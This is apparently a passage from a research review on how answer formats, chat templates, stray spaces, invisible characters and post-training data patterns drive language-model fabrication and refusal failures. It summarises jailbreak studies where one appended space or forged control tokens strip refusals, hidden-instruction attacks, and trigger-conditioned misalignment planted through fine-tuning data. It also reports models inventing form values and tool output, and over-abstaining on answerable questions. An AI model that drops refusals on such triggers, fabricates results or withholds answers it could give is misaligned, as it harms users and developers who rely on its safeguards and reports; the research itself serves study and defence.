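Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave eleven models groups of five questions about a passage and deleted the correct answers to two questions in each group. In one version, the model chose from a pooled list of options, and the instructions allowed it to answer "none". In the other, each question had its own options, including "none of these". All eleven models gave fewer false answers in the second version. Qwen2.5 7B, which never used Usman's escape value for sentiment under enforcement, answered 94.5% of the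 unanswerable questions in the first version and 38.0% in the second. The "none of these" option may not explain the whole difference, because the pooled list also contained more tempting wrong answers.

Giving the models a way to abstain also led ten of the eleven to decline more questions that they could have answered from the options. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate of wrong abstentions rose from 3.2% to 26.8%.

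In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found an even stronger reaction in twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were ordinary trivia, and the prompt stated how sure a model should be before answering. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than a percentage point. When Moon forced these models to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so they must have withheld many correct answers when the line was added.

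These models seem to respond to the words "I abstain" more than to their own chance of being right. An escape value can therefore lower the fabrication rate without making a model better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. A test can detect this only if it includes answerable questions. It is unclear why Usman's small models reacted so little. The placement of the option may matter, since Moon put it in a sentence that applied to the whole reply and Usman put it in the definition of each field, but nobody has compared the two placements on the same questions.

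### Is a required field formatting?

One could object that PhantomFill does not study formatting at all, because a required field with a closed list amounts to an instruction to choose one of the listed values. A model that chooses one is following that instruction, like a student who must tick a box in an exam. GPT-5.5's results fit this reading, since the model was honest on all 40 posts once the form allowed it.

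But a company that wants a sentiment field filled in wants the true sentiment, and whoever reads the resulting dashboard sees "mixed" but not the form that produced it. Specialists in data extraction also treat such entries as errors, not as obedience. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models pull data out of documents, classifies a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is empty, and distinguishes this from omission, where the model leaves out a value that exists.

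The developer may also rule out an honest answer without meaning to. According to *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its enforced JSON, developers must mark every field as required, and to let the model leave a field empty, they have to add null as an allowed value. The guide's example is a weather function whose temperature unit is first "F" or "C", and then "F", "C" or null. Without null, the model has to choose one of the listed units. The guide does warn that enforcement "can result in hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to the schema". The problem with Usman's inputs is harder to anticipate, because a post with thousands of replies seems to suit a form about public reaction.

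*Structured output generating meaningless data*, an April 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, concerns a form with a required field for an email address taken from the user's message. If the software enforces the address format, the model cannot fill the field truthfully when the message contains no address, because an empty entry is not a valid address. According to a post in the thread, the description of the form that the model receives does not mention the address format.

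PhantomFill shows that whoever writes the answer form can get false statements from a model that would decline to answer in prose. The objection is right that it does not show that a harmless-looking change of markup can do the same. This difference matters less for an attack than it seems, because in a long form it is easy to overlook that a field does not allow null.

The best evidence on the effect of markup alone comes from *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026). The experiment used 31 prompts with many valid answers, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one word, either in plain text or inside JSON. The JSON ruled out no answers, but it changed which ones the models chose. Asked to pick any word, they said "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON. Asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 named cerulean in none of 20 plain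 replies and all of 20 JSON replies. Enforcing the JSON, rather than only requesting it, had almost no further effect. None of these answers is false, so the experiment doesn't test honesty directly.

A format request can also affect secrecy. In a red-team exercise described in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) found that such a request changed what a company's support assistant disclosed.

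### Accuracy under a required format

Most research on answer formats is about whether they make models worse at solving problems. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic. For six open models, asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by blocking tokens that would break the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the request. Three recent closed models, including Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss when the prompt only asked for the format. Letting the open models solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of their lost accuracy.

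Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses to formatting depends on how close it is to its limit. On hard competition mathematics, a detailed JSON form left Sonnet 4.6 at about 89% but lowered Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%. On the harder AIME problems, Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers out of 133.

The two studies seem to disagree about Haiku 4.5, which gained about a point from JSON on the mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used. Length probably explains much of the difference. Fan used harder problems and a form with many fields, and attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Unfinished replies are a failure of the set-up, as with Mehta's 24-token limit. But length does not explain everything, because the older GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when the limit was four times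 higher and it finished every reply.

These results have little bearing on honesty. Every problem has a correct answer that fits the form, so a wrong answer is most likely a reasoning error. Models can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy on the hard mathematics problems but invented a reaction in 90% of the required forms about posts, while Haiku lost 36 points on the problems and invented nothing in those forms. Reasoning first helps a model find a correct answer, but it cannot help when the form has no place for one. Usman ran GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, and it still filled in all 40 forms.

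### Paragraph breaks in image descriptions

*Skip \n* (Han, Bai and colleagues, 2024) linked fabrication to a true formatting token, the paragraph break. Six open vision-language models, which read images as well as text, described 5,000 photographs and invented more objects after their own paragraph breaks than before them. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, 21% of the passages before a break and 57% of those after it mentioned an object that was not in the picture. (The study swaps the definitions of its two measures, and these figures follow the standard definition.) Han and colleagues suggest that a paragraph break in training data often signals a change of subject, so the model moves on to something new even when the picture contains nothing new to describe.

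The comparison exaggerates the effect of the break. By the later part of a description, a model has already covered the obvious objects, so it may make mistakes there with or without a break. Two further experiments better separate the effect of the break from the effect of its position. When the researchers inserted a break after the first, second or third sentence, the share of LLaVA's descriptions with an invented object rose from 52% to between 55% and 61%. Preventing the model from producing line breaks lowered the share to 39%. Part of that drop came from shorter descriptions, because at equal length the share was 45% with breaks and 39% without.

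A break thus changed the rate by roughly four to nine points in this model. In BakLLaVA, a break after the first sentence slightly lowered the rate. The researchers described the insertion as an attack, but it requires control over the model's output during generation, which an ordinary user of a hosted chatbot does not have. Even in 2024, they did not find the problem in GPT-4, and they did not settle whether it would disappear in larger models. The study shows that a meaningless token in a reply can raise fabrication somewhat, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

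### Why the layout of the prompt had no such effect

Usman's results are compatible with Eliav's null result, because markup in a source text never stops a model from declining to answer. When GPT-5.5 could decline, it behaved much like Eliav's models.

However, the freedom to decline cannot be the whole explanation. Haiku 4.5 fabricated nothing in Eliav's experiment, but it invented a public reaction in 55% of its prose replies in Usman's, where it was equally free to say that it did not know. The questions probably account for this difference. A model has no basis for guessing a specific fact about one of Eliav's invented places, but it can use the content of a post to guess what people might think of it.

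Neither study therefore shows how a required field would affect the answer to a question about a specific missing fact. GPT-5.5 invented no customer quotations even when a field required one, because it could write a disclaimer there instead. If the field had accepted only a number, such as the diameter of one of Eliav's stars, the model would have had to violate the format or make up a figure.

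## Experiments on refusals: added characters and control tokens

Adding a single space has changed how often models refuse harmful requests far more than any prompt layout has changed how often they fabricate. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who noticed the effect in the small chat model Vicuna-7B. They gave eight open models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of prompts such as requests for misinformation or help with crimes. Each model answered first with its normal chat template and then with one space added at the end of the template, just before the reply.

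### One space after the template

The table gives the percentage of replies that the study counted as harmful. The last column gives the percentage that, after the space was added, began with a number, which is relevant to the proposed explanation. The two rates for Llama-7B, an older model, come from the 2025 conference version of the study.

| Model | Normal template | One space added | Replies beginning with a number, space added |
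|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 | 82 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 | 0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 | 97 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 | 0 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vicuna went from refusing almost every request to refusing none. MPT's rise of six points could be chance in a sample of 100, and Llama 3 changed in only three cases. Larger models were also vulnerable. In the conference version, Lin and colleagues report a rise from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B and from 22% to 79% for Mixtral.

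The effect of the space depends heavily on its position. In Vicuna-7B, a space at the start of the template, before the user's message or directly after it left the rate of harmful replies at 3%, so a user who types a stray space does not raise the rate. Other whitespace at the end of the template had weaker effects on Vicuna: the rate was 26% after a line break, 21% after two spaces and 6% after a tab. Lin and colleagues describe their method as a way to probe models, not as a practical attack.

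The conference version also covers two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interfaces let developers write the first characters of the reply. Adding a space did not raise either model's rate, which stayed at 0% for Claude and fell from 19% to 15% for GPT-3.5. Adding the digit "1" raised the rate to 28% for Claude and 58% for GPT-3.5. According to the abstract, both models "demonstrate the same behavior" as the open ones, which is true of single characters in general but not of the space. The "1" is also not a formatting token, since any reader would take it as the start of a numbered list.

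### Why a space might start a list

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the models' training text, where a lone space is rare and usually comes before a number. In the web text they tokenized, numbers made up 53% to 100% of the tokens after a lone space, depending on the tokenizer. A model whose input ends in a lone space is therefore likely to begin its reply with a number, which usually opens a list. "I'm sorry" is unlikely to follow "1.", so the model writes the list instead of the refusal. Lists are also common in chatbot replies, appearing in about 27% of a public collection of 365,184.

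Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral fit this account well. All three usually began their replies with a number after the added space, but never did under the normal template. Lin and colleagues also compared the 5, 10, 30 and 100 most likely first tokens with and without the space. The two sets overlapped little in the affected models, but were almost identical in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when the comparison covered 100 tokens.

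The account does not explain several results. ChatGLM and Llama-7B lost most of their refusals without starting with a number. Llama-7B may still have written lists, because its first token was always a space and a number could have come second, but ChatGLM usually began with a letter. The 2024 version states that all models except Llama 2 and Llama 3 tended to produce numbers, while the 2025 version says only that "several" did, which matches the data better. The overlap of likely tokens is also an unreliable guide to the change in refusals, since MPT had one of the lowest overlaps and one of the smallest changes.

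The added space had no effect on Llama 2, even though its tokenizer places numbers after 96% of lone spaces. Lin and colleagues suspect that post-training protected it, because Llama 2 begins every reply with a space. To test this, they trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, with a space before each example for only one copy. When they added the space to the template, the copy trained with spaces gave harmful replies to 23% of requests, and the other copy to 99%. This is the study's best causal evidence, because the copies differed in only one respect. The copy trained with spaces remained vulnerable to punctuation marks.

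The 2024 version also contains a mathematical argument about attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Let s be the vector that represents the added token, q the vector of an earlier token that matters for the decision to refuse, and H a matrix of learned weights. The share of attention that the last position gives to q is

exp(sᵀHq) / Σ exp(sᵀHx),

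where the sum runs over all tokens x, including s itself. If there are fewer safety-relevant tokens than dimensions, some nonzero s satisfies sᵀHq = 0 for all of them. The numerator is then 1, and because the sum includes exp(sᵀHs), the share is at most exp(−sᵀHs). If H is positive definite, scaling s up makes this as small as one likes. A suitable last token could thus draw nearly all the attention away from the harmful part of a request. But the proof shows only that such a vector exists. It doesn't show that any real token has it, let alone the space.

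*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader explanation. It found that various aligned models base their safety decisions too heavily on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. This would explain why the space worked only at the end of the template, and the explanation doesn't depend on the reply being a list. Both explanations could be true, since a model could rely on the template to refuse and also tend to write a number after a lone space.

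### How the study counted harmful replies

Lin and colleagues measured harm indirectly, using a program that counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When the first authors read ten replies from each of the eight models, they agreed with the program in 74 of 80 cases (92.5%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 97%). The errors included harmless answers, refusals in another language, and gibberish or code.

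The agreement may be lower for the replies that matter most. Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused almost everything, so part of the sample probably consisted of plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Lists are harder to classify. When asked for a guide to identity theft, ChatGLM began a numbered list by saying that identity theft is a serious crime and that people should protect their personal information. A reply like this contains no refusal phrase and no harmful help, but the program counts it as harmful. If the space makes lists more common, it may also make this error more common.

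In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of measure can matter. They sent harmful requests to Vicuna without its usual template and scored the same replies in two ways. A search for refusal phrases counted 90.6% of the replies as harmful, while Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe content, counted 40.4%. The figures for Mistral were closer, at 65.2% and 55.6%. Llama Guard makes mistakes too, and in one test of Google's Gemini it counted more replies as harmful than the phrase search did.

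The space clearly weakened Vicuna's refusals, since six errors in 80 are too few to explain a 97-point rise. The 100% figure measures how often Vicuna's replies lacked the usual refusal phrases, and the share that would have helped a criminal was probably lower. The manual review found that this mismatch was worse for other characters, which more often produced gibberish.

### Why a lost refusal is not a lie

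A model that stops refusing violates its developer's policy, but it does not deceive the user by complying. With the space added, Mistral explained how to break into a government database, Vicuna wrote fake news and ChatGLM wrote a phishing email, all as the user had requested.

When a model stops refusing a request, its assessment of the request may not have changed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent an instruction's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless. An added space could likewise suppress a refusal without changing the model's representation of harm, though Lin and colleagues did not look for this.

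Lin and colleagues came closest to testing honesty with a set of school mathematics problems. With an added space, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 38.7% to 36.3% under strict scoring and from 42.2% to 40.9% under lenient scoring. The same space nearly tripled the model's rate of harmful replies, so the effect on refusals did not extend to the model's knowledge in general. But a wrong sum is usually a mistake rather than a lie, and every problem had an answer. A better test would pair the added space with questions about missing facts, like Eliav's.

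### Templates, invisible characters and unusual tokens

Later work found similar weaknesses in other parts of the input. Jiang and colleagues found that all eight models they tested, both open and closed, could give harmful replies when a user departed from the expected template. Lin and colleagues found that this can happen without an attacker. Most models produced more harmful replies when given another model's template, as an engineer might do by mistake, than when given their own.

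Invisible characters are a purer case of formatting, because a person sees no difference. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) added them to harmful requests for four open models from 2023 and 2024. Random sequences raised the rate of harmful replies by 0 to 16 percentage points, while sequences found by an automated search raised it to between 80% and 100%. Most of the effect came from the search, so invisibility alone was evidently not enough.

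A model may also refuse less often when the same text is split into different tokens. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck split harmful requests in unusual ways for versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The models still understood the requests but refused them less often. An ordinary chatbot user could not do this directly, because the service's tokenizer splits each message. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) points out that the evidence for this weakness in refusals comes only from English.

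All three kinds of change can weaken refusals without changing what a person reads in the request. None of these experiments tested whether the changes also cause fabrication.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Some newer models still depend on the template to refuse. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives the percentage of replies to harmful requests from one test set, StrongReject, that a version of Llama Guard judged safe. The last two columns show the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior.

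| Model | With template | Without template | Fine-tuned, with template | Fine-tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 65.2 | 99.4 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 35.1 | 34.5 | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 50.5 | 63.6 | 99.8 | 96.9 |

Qwen3-4B lost 28 points without its template. The two DeepSeek models gave many unsafe replies to begin with, and without the template the 7B model lost less than a point and the 14B model became safer. Fine-tuning made all three models safer both with and without the template, but it also made their safety depend more on the template. Averaged over three test sets, the gap between the two conditions grew from 1.2 to 12.8 points in the 7B model, from −1.3 to 7.6 in the 14B model and from 13.8 to 15.8 in Qwen3-4B. This supports Leong and colleagues' view that safety training can make refusals depend on the template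 instead of the request. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found that training a small model to learn from a larger one weakens refusals more when the training uses the chat template.

A missing template poses limited practical danger. A user of a hosted chatbot normally cannot remove the template, and someone who runs an open model has more direct ways to eliminate its refusals. Forged control tokens are a more realistic threat because, on the open models that Yang and colleagues audited, anyone who can write text into the prompt can produce them.

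The most recent evidence on closed models comes from trivia questions rather than refusals. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 questions with clear answers. Each question contained invisible characters that spelled out an instruction to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint about the characters, no model gave the hidden answer in more than 1.1% of replies (about one in a typical batch of 90). With a tool for running code but no hint, the highest rate was 11%. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible models gave the hidden answer 98% to 100% of the time.

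Graves's method is a hidden instruction, like the white text in the Connecticut court filing, because the invisible characters encode words and the high rates required the model to decode and obey them. It resembles a formatting attack on honesty because characters that nobody can see lead a model that knows the right answer to give a wrong one. Graves's data could also show a true formatting effect, in which the invisible characters cause errors without being decoded. The grading has a category for replies that match neither the visible nor the hidden answer, but Graves reports only how often models followed the hidden instruction.

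None of these studies repeated the appended-space test on a closed model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude suggest that a plain space had stopped working on some well-trained models by 2024. It is unknown whether another meaningless character works on the strongest models of December 2026.

### Two early cases from products

Two reports from the summer of 2023 describe stranger failures in OpenAI's models. *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* (Carlini, 2023) describes how GPT-4, while writing code about a tokenizer, broke off and answered a question about obesity that nobody had asked. Its reply had contained a control token that marks the end of a document. Carlini guesses that the chat software stopped only at a different token, which marks the end of a conversation, so the model kept running and began a new, unrelated document. The model ignored the token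 when a user typed it, so the failure occurred only when the model produced the token itself. Carlini calls the bug "not really an exploit" and writes that OpenAI was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

The second report, *Don't you (forget NLP)* by Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023), comes from Dropbox's security team. They told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a short text and to reply with a fixed sentence saying it did not know if the text did not contain the answer. They then put more and more control characters, such as backspace codes, in front of the question. When asked for the title of a science fiction film that the text did not mention, the model at first replied that it did not know. After several hundred control characters, it broke the operator's rule and named the film correctly.

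With the longest runs, the replies had no connection to the question. GPT-3.5 answered "What is this?" by writing about a cubic polynomial, and it gave 100 digits of π when asked for the first 100 words of its prompt. The second reply is close to a formatting-induced fabrication, because the model answered a question about its prompt with material that had no basis in the prompt. GPT-4 showed similar effects only with much longer runs, in a version that could read more text.

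The length of the input may have caused part of this, since thousands of extra tokens separated the instructions from the question. Length is unlikely to be the whole cause, because GPT-3.5 still answered both of two questions when the team put 4,000 backspaces in a different encoding between them. The team did not report a comparison with equally long runs of ordinary words, which would have separated the effect of length from that of the characters.

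A single case can prove that a failure is possible in a particular version of a product, but not how often it occurs, and Carlini's explanation of the cause remains a guess. The Dropbox tests are more informative because a script repeated the procedure with six questions and several lengths. However, the published script runs each question only once at each length, so it does not measure failure rates. Both reports cover models from 2023, and neither shows whether the same inputs would affect a current model.

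Carlini found the bug by chance, and Dropbox was testing models for its own products, so neither case was an attack by an outsider. None of the works cited here reports anyone maliciously using plain formatting to make a model fabricate. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a reader who sees a false answer cannot easily tell that invisible characters caused it.

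## Training studies: how a format becomes a trigger

Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 can reply, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute failures like this to accidental patterns in post-training data, the examples that turn a text predictor into an assistant. If they are right, someone who controls part of that data might deliberately train a model to give false answers to questions written in a particular form.

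Murray and colleagues also asked Haiku about a grid of small sums, and it denied most of them, except when the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently. The researchers then wrote a question about 2+5=7 in 60 ways and gave Haiku each version 20 times. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Replies that said no |
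|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2 + 5=7? | 100% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is 2+5=7? Answer only yes or no. | 95% |

Putting brackets around 2+5, which changes nothing for a human reader, reduced the denials from 20 out of 20 to none, a change far too large to be chance. Extra spaces had no effect on the denials. Murray and colleagues see no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in the results. They tried the rewrites on only one sum, so brackets may not help with others.

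Haiku gives the correct sum right after denying it, so the false denial does not come from ignorance. Anyone who reads the whole reply will notice the contradiction, but when the question asks for only yes or no, the reader may get a false answer with nothing to correct it. The model may output "No" before it has worked out the sum, though the researchers did not test this.

### Datasets with different styles

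Developers assemble post-training data from many sets. One may teach a model to write code, another to refuse harmful requests and a third to correct a user's false assumptions. Each set has its own style. The examples show what the model should do but rarely where the behavior should stop, so a prompt's style can predict the right reply as well as its meaning can. Murray and colleagues call this problem "chunky post-training", after the separate chunks of data.

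For a feature f of the prompt and a behavior b, one can measure the accidental link as

P(b | f) = (examples with both f and b) / (examples with f).

Anthropic does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can calculate this for Haiku. Murray and colleagues instead studied Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. More than 100,000 of the training examples pair a two-part mathematics problem with an answer that includes the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the answers to problems with parts numbered 1 and 2, and the finished model often repeats it.

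The phrase is harmless, which makes it convenient for an experiment. Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model on different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. Versions that never saw the phrase in this training never wrote it, so the model did not learn it from its earlier training on general text. Adding examples without the phrase made it less common in the model's answers.

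### Tracing a failure to its data

Most accidental links are harder to spot than a repeated phrase. Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF to find them. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every reply, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The tool then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning.

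To find what triggered a bad reply, TURF has one model write descriptions of the reply without knowing what is wrong with it. A second model picks the descriptions that best explain the failure. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training replies and counts how many of the prompts behind those replies belong to each group. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose group has the highest count.

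For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. In the training data, 831 of the 1,000 closest matches came with prompts in formal, elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The tool also traced some false statements. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models, apparently because 220 training prompts, about 0.02% of the data, taught it to name Ai2 as its own maker.

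A high count makes a feature worth testing but does not show that it causes the behavior. The tool does not adjust for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a widespread but irrelevant feature can also get a high count. Showing causation requires changing either the prompt or the training data.

### LaTeX markup and invented tool use

Murray and colleagues changed the prompt in an experiment with LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting mathematics. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised training data. LaTeX appears in 23% of that dataset's prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python when it answers a user, so it sometimes invents the program's output.

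The researchers added LaTeX commands around the text and numbers in questions from another mathematics test, without changing the problems. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to wrong results from the invented tool calls. The effect persisted through the model's final stage of training, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

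This is good evidence that markup alone can increase fabrication. The added commands contain no information about the problem, and a model that reports the output of a program it never ran has no basis for its claim. However, the researchers measured how often the model used sympy, which is not quite the same as how often it invented a result. They also don't report retraining Tülu 3 without the suspect dataset, so the evidence for the link to that dataset is correlational.

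A second test of style compared Tülu 3 with another model, Qwen2 7B. Tülu 3's training data includes information-extraction exercises that have headings such as "Context:" and ask for a yes or no. When the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like these exercises, without asking for a short answer, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average and its score fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B barely changed on the same questions, so the new format had not simply made them harder. These errors are failures of reasoning rather than honesty, but they show that a familiar layout can stop a model from working through a problem.

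### Teaching a model to deny true facts

The best causal evidence concerns denials. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions but rest on a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the model replies that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also denied true facts in questions of this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not.

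Murray and colleagues trained new versions of the model, varying how many of these 250 examples they included and how many examples correctly answered a true question of the same form. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the model less likely to deny facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

These experiments show causation because the researchers changed the data themselves and kept the rest of the training the same. The denials rose and fell with the 250 examples under test, whereas a correlation found only in the finished model could have come from Llama's original training or from another dataset. Leaving out the larger dataset that contained the examples lowered the general rate of denials, so the examples had evidently combined with a broader habit of contradicting users.

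The trigger in this experiment is the wording of a question, "When did X invent Y?", which a person can see and understand. The experiment therefore shows how a model can learn to deny facts it may well know, but not that a space or a line break can have the same effect. The number of examples is still worrying, because if a planted format worked as well as this question form, a hostile supplier of training data would need to slip in only a few hundred.

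### How long the links last

Later training does not reliably remove these habits. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after supervised training, after training on preferred replies and after the final reinforcement learning. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others without a clear pattern, but generally did not eliminate them. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which shared the same supervised data, all showed the habits measured, though the smallest showed them most consistently.

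Additional text in the prompt weakens them much more. When the researchers put earlier exchanges before the invention questions, Tülu 3 denied fewer true facts, even when those exchanges were examples of denials. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to react to a short question on its own. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts also greatly lowered the failure rates of Claude models. An attack based on an accidental habit may therefore work on a model with no system prompt but fail in a product, where the operator's instructions come before the user's question.

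### A code template that reveals bad training

A format can also control much broader misbehavior. Betley and colleagues found earlier that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice or express extreme views on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing the bad examples with ordinary helpful conversations, which seems to prevent the misbehavior, can hide it until a prompt resembles the bad examples.

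The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the other, it also received a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model rated as misaligned.

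| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, question only | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The template alone does not cause this behavior, since GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers with it. A developer who tested the fine-tuned models with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Averages can also be misleading, because on some questions the models misbehaved more after training on a moderate share of insecure code than on a large one.

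Training on benign data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations. Its failure rate with the template fell to 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the template but far below the rates in the table. Most of the remaining failures came from two of the eight questions.

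The judge looked for misaligned answers in general, so none of these percentages is a rate of lying. Dubiński and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and found no meaningful drop in the models they tested. But they report these scores only without the trigger, so their results don't show whether the template would also make the models less truthful.

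### Is a code template just formatting?

One could object that a Python template is a recognizable context, and that training on bad code could teach a model to associate code with bad behavior. The template also includes the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so it differs from a standard question in more than its quotation marks.

Other results in the same study support the objection. A plain note saying that the user is a Python programmer also increased misalignment, though less than the code templates did. Meaning was also enough to trigger misalignment in an experiment with recipes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% for fish dishes containing poison and the rest for safe dishes without fish. On three of the test questions, the model gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, and never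 when it did not.

The objection explains the Python result but not every case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 prompts told the model to put its answer between the words START and END in angle brackets. The model learned to associate these markers with Hitler, though they have nothing to do with him. It normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but with the format instruction it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

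The planted trigger here is an answer format, and it makes the model say something false about itself. Whether the model is lying or playing a role is debatable. The trigger was also unreliable, and an attacker who planted one like it would have to consider what else was in the prompt. Adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 69%, and telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying lowered it to zero.

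Two more versions of the Python test would help separate the effect of form from that of meaning. One would keep the string format but remove every mention of code, which would show how much the markup contributes on its own. The other would mention code but ask for an ordinary reply, and the note about the programmer comes close to this.

### Training on obvious lies

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on "Obvious Lies", a dataset of 6,000 trivia questions paired with confident wrong answers. During training, a system prompt instructed the model to answer trivia incorrectly and to handle every other input truthfully and helpfully. Developers call this method inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model has less reason to adopt a bad behavior in general if it was asked for that behavior during training.

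Under the same system prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 21.6% of the time after training on lies written by another model, Qwen3-32B, and 11.6% of the time after training on its own lies. Before the training, it gave almost none. The open questions were not trivia, so the prompt had explicitly asked for truthful and helpful answers to them. The version trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers under two similarly worded prompts, one of which said that the model gives right answers to trivia.

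The experiment mainly shows that training on false answers can have wider effects that appear only under certain prompts. Despite its name, it provides little evidence about how often a trained model lies. The final test did not ask trivia questions, and the trigger was a sentence with a clear meaning.

DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on Qwen's lies, 3.1% when the training examples included Qwen's written reasoning, and 6.3% when they included only the empty tags that normally surround such reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the tags alone may have had some effect. But Qwen reasoned before answering only in the last two cases, so the answers themselves may have differed from those in the first.

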